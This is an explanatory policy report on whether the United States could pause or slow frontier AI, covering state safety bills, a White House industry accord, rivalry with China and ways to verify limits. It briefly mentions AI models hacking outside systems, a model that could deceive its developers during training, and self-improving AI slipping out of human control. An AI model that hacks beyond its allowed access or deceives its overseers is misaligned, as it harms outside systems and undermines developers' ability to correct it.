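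Trump also expects AI to make the country much richer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he thinks will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, a pause would be expensive. For example, if AI would raise American output by 1%, a one-year pause would cost roughly $300 billion. The pause would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a disaster costing a full year's output, about $30 trillion, by more than one percentage point. So even someone who expects large benefits from AI could support a pause if they thought it would make AI noticeably safer.

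Trump doesn't think AI poses much danger. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said on 14 September, in a phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Smaller harms had already happened by then, including the attack on Hugging Face. Later that month The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In June, however, the administration had acted before a harm happened, banning two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking.

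Sacks also objected that Amodei's call looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. This has happened in other industries. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported federal regulation of tobacco, and critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Trump made nearly the opposite argument, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. The same rule is unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and protect them. Most of the state bills have spared smaller developers anyway.

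Sacks also suspected that the companies wanted to slow down partly because they would face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If so, the law already gives them a reason to be careful. But courts award damages after the harm is done, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Who could stop a training run?

No federal agency approves AI training the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves reactors. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't let officials forbid them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), called for faster innovation and less regulation, along with research into how AI systems work and tests of frontier models for national security risks. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let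 companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

A president couldn't simply order a pause. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. An order to halt private training runs would probably face the same objection unless an existing law authorized it.

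Some existing laws give the government limited power to restrict AI. The White House used export controls for its June ban because it had no AI safety law. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are better suited to blocking a model's release than to stopping a company from training one in the United States. But the ban showed that the government could take a leading model off the market, so weak legal powers don't explain why the administration made no attempt to slow AI down in September.

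Congress could create a clear power to impose a pause. The bill would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029.

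Congress has so far held many hearings on AI but passed few laws on it. In September 2023 senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence. Two years later they introduced a bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Neither proposal became law. The best-known AI measure that did, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, bans publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent.

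The warnings of September 2026 didn't change this. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson called the subject a "top priority" but added that "we don't need everybody to panic right now", and members left for the recess. By the end of the month he was promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He risked little by waiting, because so few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

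### Congress against the states

Because Congress had passed no safety rules, states began to write their own. From 2025, the biggest fight over AI in Congress was about pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would hurt start-ups most and help China. Opponents included many Republican governors and attorneys general, who wanted to keep their states' laws on issues such as child safety and faked voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision from the bill. An attempt to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed that winter.

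In December 2025, Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so he also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The resulting White House framework, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was still only a proposal in summer 2026.

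The 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. Congress could instead set a strong national standard in exchange for overriding the states, and companies that dislike dealing with fifty legislatures might accept one. So far neither party has found a version that can pass.

### California's SB 1047

The best test of whether an American government would restrict frontier AI was California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024 by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required safeguards rather than a pause. Before training a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. No released model was publicly known to have passed that threshold.

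The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year. California's attorney general could have sued after a serious harm, or asked a court to stop a dangerous model when such harm was imminent.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on national security threats should come from the federal government. Others worried that the bill would hurt open-weight models, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded and might be blamed for what those people did with them. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spoke against it, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats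 in Congress. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Wiener weakened it in August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting when the attorney general could sue. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

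A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so his complaint about size can't have been decisive. Between the veto and the signing, an expert group that he had set up, co-led by Li, recommended that California focus on making companies disclose more. SB 53 does this and leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that the industry had fought hardest. New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The state legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the act in December 2025.

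| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Developer must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
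| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The public should learn more about what companies are doing because of these laws, but nobody can use them to make a company wait. The laws may also fail to cover some of the models they were written for. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall below SB 53's threshold, unless their later training, which the law also counts, puts them above it.

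### What did the money buy?

AI companies have spent a lot to influence these decisions. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that total covers its lobbying on all subjects.

AI companies and investors have put much more money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It supports light national rules in place of state ones. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

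The effect of this spending is much harder to determine. Both Leading the Future and Public First Action work through affiliated funds for each party, so the Democrats' victory in November doesn't show which group spent more effectively. The primary results were mixed. In North Carolina in March, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly survived a challenge after a fund supported by Anthropic's money spent more than $1 million on her behalf. In Illinois two weeks later, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Foushee's race was close enough for the money to have decided it, but many other factors could have done so too. Funds also tend to back candidates who are already likely to win, so their win rate overstates their influence.

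Older research on Congress suggests that donations do more to get a politician's attention than to change votes. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress, most of which had found no clear effect. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection that the attendees were donors. Those offices made a member of Congress or a senior aide available three to four times as often as the others. Access could matter more than usual with AI, because few politicians know the subject well and many get their information from whoever comes to see them.

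The important votes on AI give little evidence that the industry can buy legislators. California's legislature passed SB 1047 even though three of the largest AI companies opposed it, and 99 senators voted to protect state laws that the industry wanted to override. The industry's main successes came from single officials, Newsom in 2024 and Trump in 2025, and nobody has shown that money caused either decision. Spending could also discourage politicians from proposing bills at all, which wouldn't show up in a count of votes.

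### The White House Accord

Sixteen days after refusing a slowdown, Trump brought the heads of the main AI companies to the White House and offered them an agreement to police themselves. He, Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta to four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

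1. **Internal controls** on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
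4. **An independent committee of the company's board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Vice President JD Vance presented the agreement as a better approach than regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

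On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that the phrase in the accord just means AI, so the accord isn't specifically about superintelligence. The new name could make it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, because in official language that now sounds like a ban on all AI.

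The accord originally had no deadlines. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy. His director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies, with SpaceX now replacing xAI, had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

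Opinions of the accord depend largely on whether people trust companies to supervise themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered self-regulation a positive step in many ways but thought the accord left questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies could still decide their own level of oversight. The auditors will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so weak controls could easily pass. If the standards set in January are demanding, they would answer much of this objection.

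Even demanding standards would not amount to a slowdown. The accord sets no limit on how capable a model can become or how quickly, has no penalties, and doesn't apply to developers that didn't sign. It also doesn't include the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for. If an auditor finds next spring that a model still in training is deceiving its developers, the auditor would report this to a committee of the company's own board, which has promised to get the problem fixed but doesn't have to halt training in the meantime.

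## Has rivalry with China ruled out a pause?

Rivalry with China is a good reason for the United States not to stop AI development alone for several years. It is a much weaker reason not to seek a joint slowdown, which the two governments have barely discussed in public. People who say that China rules out a pause usually argue in three steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.
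2. China would not stop if the United States did.
3. An American pause would therefore hand China the lead.

President Trump used this argument to refuse a slowdown, but many people who worry far more than he does about AI risk also accept much of it.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The belief that a lead would be decisive depends mostly on automated AI research. A country whose AI builds better AI might turn a lead of a few months into one that its rivals could never close, then use it to break into their networks or weaken their nuclear deterrents. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His company, Anthropic, bases its case partly on the regime, which it argues already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents,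 hack foreign governments and strengthen its army. These are reasons to want someone other than the Chinese Communist Party to have the best AI, but they don't show that a small lead would let either country dominate the other.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked in which abilities the United States would need a lead, how large that lead would have to be, and why a somewhat better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling eastern Europe or building its own bomb. AI could be different because, unlike a bomb, it might design a better version of itself. But Bauschard points out that if AI becomes powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, Americans can't assume they will still control it.

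A lead also lasts only while the leader keeps its model to itself. LawAI, which studies AI and the law, notes that a model is computer code, so the leader could give its rival a copy at almost no cost, and neither would gain a decisive military advantage. A country with ten times as many chips could still run ten times as many copies, so sharing the model wouldn't make the two equal. Sharing would also spread any dangerous abilities the model had.

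### How far behind is China?

Most estimates compare models anyone can download with the best models that companies sell access to. This roughly measures the gap between the countries, because the best downloadable models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. Others have found larger gaps, particularly in cybersecurity. Epoch AI tracks cybersecurity separately in *Open-weight models*, as does Britain's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found that the size of the gap depended heavily on whether developers could see the questions.

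| Source | What it compared | How far behind the best open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined benchmark scores | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
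| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

A three-month gap is bigger than it sounds because AI is improving so quickly. In METR's latest trend, the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the best American model could do a 40-hour task, a model three months behind could do one of about 22 hours, and a model six and a half months behind could do one of about 11 hours.

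The difference between public and private test results suggests that some developers of open models have trained towards the public tests, in which case the headline figure would understate the gap. The estimates also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had at least three in early December, one well ahead of anything it sold, and nobody outside China knows what Chinese companies have kept back. The estimates don't separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of it being open, either. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, further than Kimi.

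Test scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which matters a lot if those copies are doing research or fighting a war. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have world-class researchers but too few chips. The company supports export controls that would benefit it, though those controls were also meant to cause a chip shortage. A model can also be dangerous even if it trails the leaders. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

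### Would China stop?

Chinese officials have not offered to slow AI development, and no American government has publicly proposed that both countries slow down. China's response to Amodei's September essay is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a real offer. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

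But Amodei's essay called for China to cooperate on pacing while the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ABC News reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like under those conditions. China could reasonably see a joint limit on the speed of development as a way to preserve America's lead, and might prefer a fixed limit on capability, which would let it catch up.

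Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but neither government's announcement mentioned speed.

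China regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register it, and those whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment first. Much of that assessment is about political content. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they can delay a product but not a training run. A Chinese standards body, TC260, has also published a safety framework with a special tier for the most advanced systems. That tier starts near the 10²⁶ operations that American lawmakers have used as a threshold, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva.

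At the same time, China's government wants AI to be widely used. A plan it published in August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach 90% adoption by 2030. China's leaders seem to want both to keep AI under control and to catch up with the United States, and they haven't said which they would choose if they had to.

### What would a slowdown give away?

Suppose China is three months behind the United States and improves as fast as the United States has been improving. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in three months. If the United States slowed to half speed, China would catch up in six months, and at 90% of full speed, in two and a half years. In general, if the United States leads by *L* months and slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

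In all of these cases, when China catches up, the best AI in the world is only three months behind where it would otherwise have been. A country acting alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead, unless it is willing to fall behind. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger of a Chinese lead, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

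But China might not keep its pace if the United States paused. Just before Amodei published his essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress partly depends on American progress, and an American pause would leave China with less to copy. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI by itself. The United States probably could for somewhat longer than the three-month figure implies, but Chinese researchers who had caught up by copying could still go further on their own.

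How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. With a lead of only a few months, the initial pause would have to be short.

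### What could inspectors check?

A joint slowdown avoids giving away the lead only if each country can tell whether the other is complying. To do that, the countries would have to count things that are hard to hide and that limit what AI developers can do, and the obvious candidates are physical.

| What to count | What outsiders can check now | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Most production of the best ones, because nearly all come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC | Where many of the chips already sold have gone |
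| Data centres | Large sites, from satellite images and their electricity use | Small or hidden sites, and what any site's computers are doing |
| Training runs | Whatever developers disclose | The size of a secret run, or whether chips are training a model or serving customers |
| AI's share of AI research | What invited evaluators such as METR report | Anything at a company that refuses them |

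The largest training runs are the easiest to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would take about a month to do 10²⁶ operations. A site that size draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set the limits low so that unmonitored chips could do little training. The most anyone could keep unmonitored is 16 H100s, which would take about five years to do even 10²⁴ operations.

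Chips that have already disappeared are a harder problem. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The wide range of the estimate also shows how little anyone knows about where existing chips are.

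Even a perfect count of chips would not show how well people were using them. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1972, when they agreed to cap missile launchers, which their satellites could see, but not warheads, which they couldn't. Both then put more warheads on each missile. A post on the blog Continuations cites the Soviet precedent in proposing a rough limit on data-centre capacity, arguing that self-improving AI needs enormous numbers of new chips. That would be one of the easier limits to check, but companies with a fixed number of chips could still make rapid progress by finding better training methods.

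GCSP relays a proposal to define the most powerful systems as those trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and with abilities well beyond the previous best. Countries would have to review that range as training methods improved, or dangerous models would start to fall below it.

### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from most to least feasible, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, then compulsory testing before release, and finally a speed limit on AI that improves itself. They would rank differently by ease of verification. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be very hard to police, because the work could take place in an ordinary laboratory with a downloaded model. Countries might agree to it anyway because they have little to gain by cheating. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrow agreement of this kind, with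 no means of verification, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A foreign government can more easily verify testing before release for models that the public can use, particularly open-weight ones, because it can download them and repeat the tests. GCSP considers such testing the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. But it would not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, which are the ones that matter most for a speed limit.

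Amodei regards evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies as the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors usually work for the bank's own country. OpenAI seems unlikely to give a Chinese official that kind of access, and a Chinese developer seems unlikely to give it to an American. The two countries might each trust evaluators from a third country, or build equipment that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing the model, but nobody has shown that such equipment works at the scale a treaty would need. IFP recommends that countries' AI institutes start developing these methods together.

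ABC News quotes Amodei's claim that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". This is plausible if both countries comply, since neither would overtake the other. It is also partly true if one of them cheats. A country that secretly continued at full speed for six months would gain six months on the other during a complete halt, but only three during a slowdown to half speed. But the countries are so close that three months could be America's entire lead.

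### From Bletchley to Manchester

International meetings on AI first focused on its dangers and later moved away from them. In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not agree to any limits.

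The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the nearest thing to a conditional pause. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise.

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, investment got at least as much attention as safety. China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. That September, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 put much of its emphasis on giving poorer countries access to the technology. Over those two years, China signed more of the main declarations than a country uninterested in AI governance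 would have, although signing required little of it.

Britain is now trying to bring the danger back to the centre. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China and that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

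- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, but none of the four aims would limit how fast it does so. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact could slow development if those standards specify what a developer must demonstrate before handing its research to AI, but if they only repeat the aims, any country could sign without changing anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that Britain will seek this agreement before passing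 a dedicated AI law, so it will be asking other countries for commitments it hasn't yet written into its own law.

### A pause that held

Scientists have stopped promising research before, across borders and without a treaty. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments.

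The 1974 moratorium was easier to keep because few laboratories could do the forbidden experiments. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier AI model, probably fewer than there were such laboratories. But the laboratories belonged to a community that published its results, so a scientist who broke the moratorium could hardly take credit for the work. Most of the American laboratories also depended on government grants, which officials could withdraw. AI companies, by contrast, keep their methods secret and raise their money from investors who expect progress.

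There was little money at stake in 1974. Genentech, which turned recombinant DNA into an industry, was founded only in 1976. The moratorium also lasted only about seven months and left most of biology unaffected. Most importantly, the scientists had a way to end it, because they knew how to build sealed laboratories and could breed weakened bacteria that would die outside them. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

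The moratorium also did not have to restrain a rival state. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, although the country had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The treaty did not require routine inspections, and Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.
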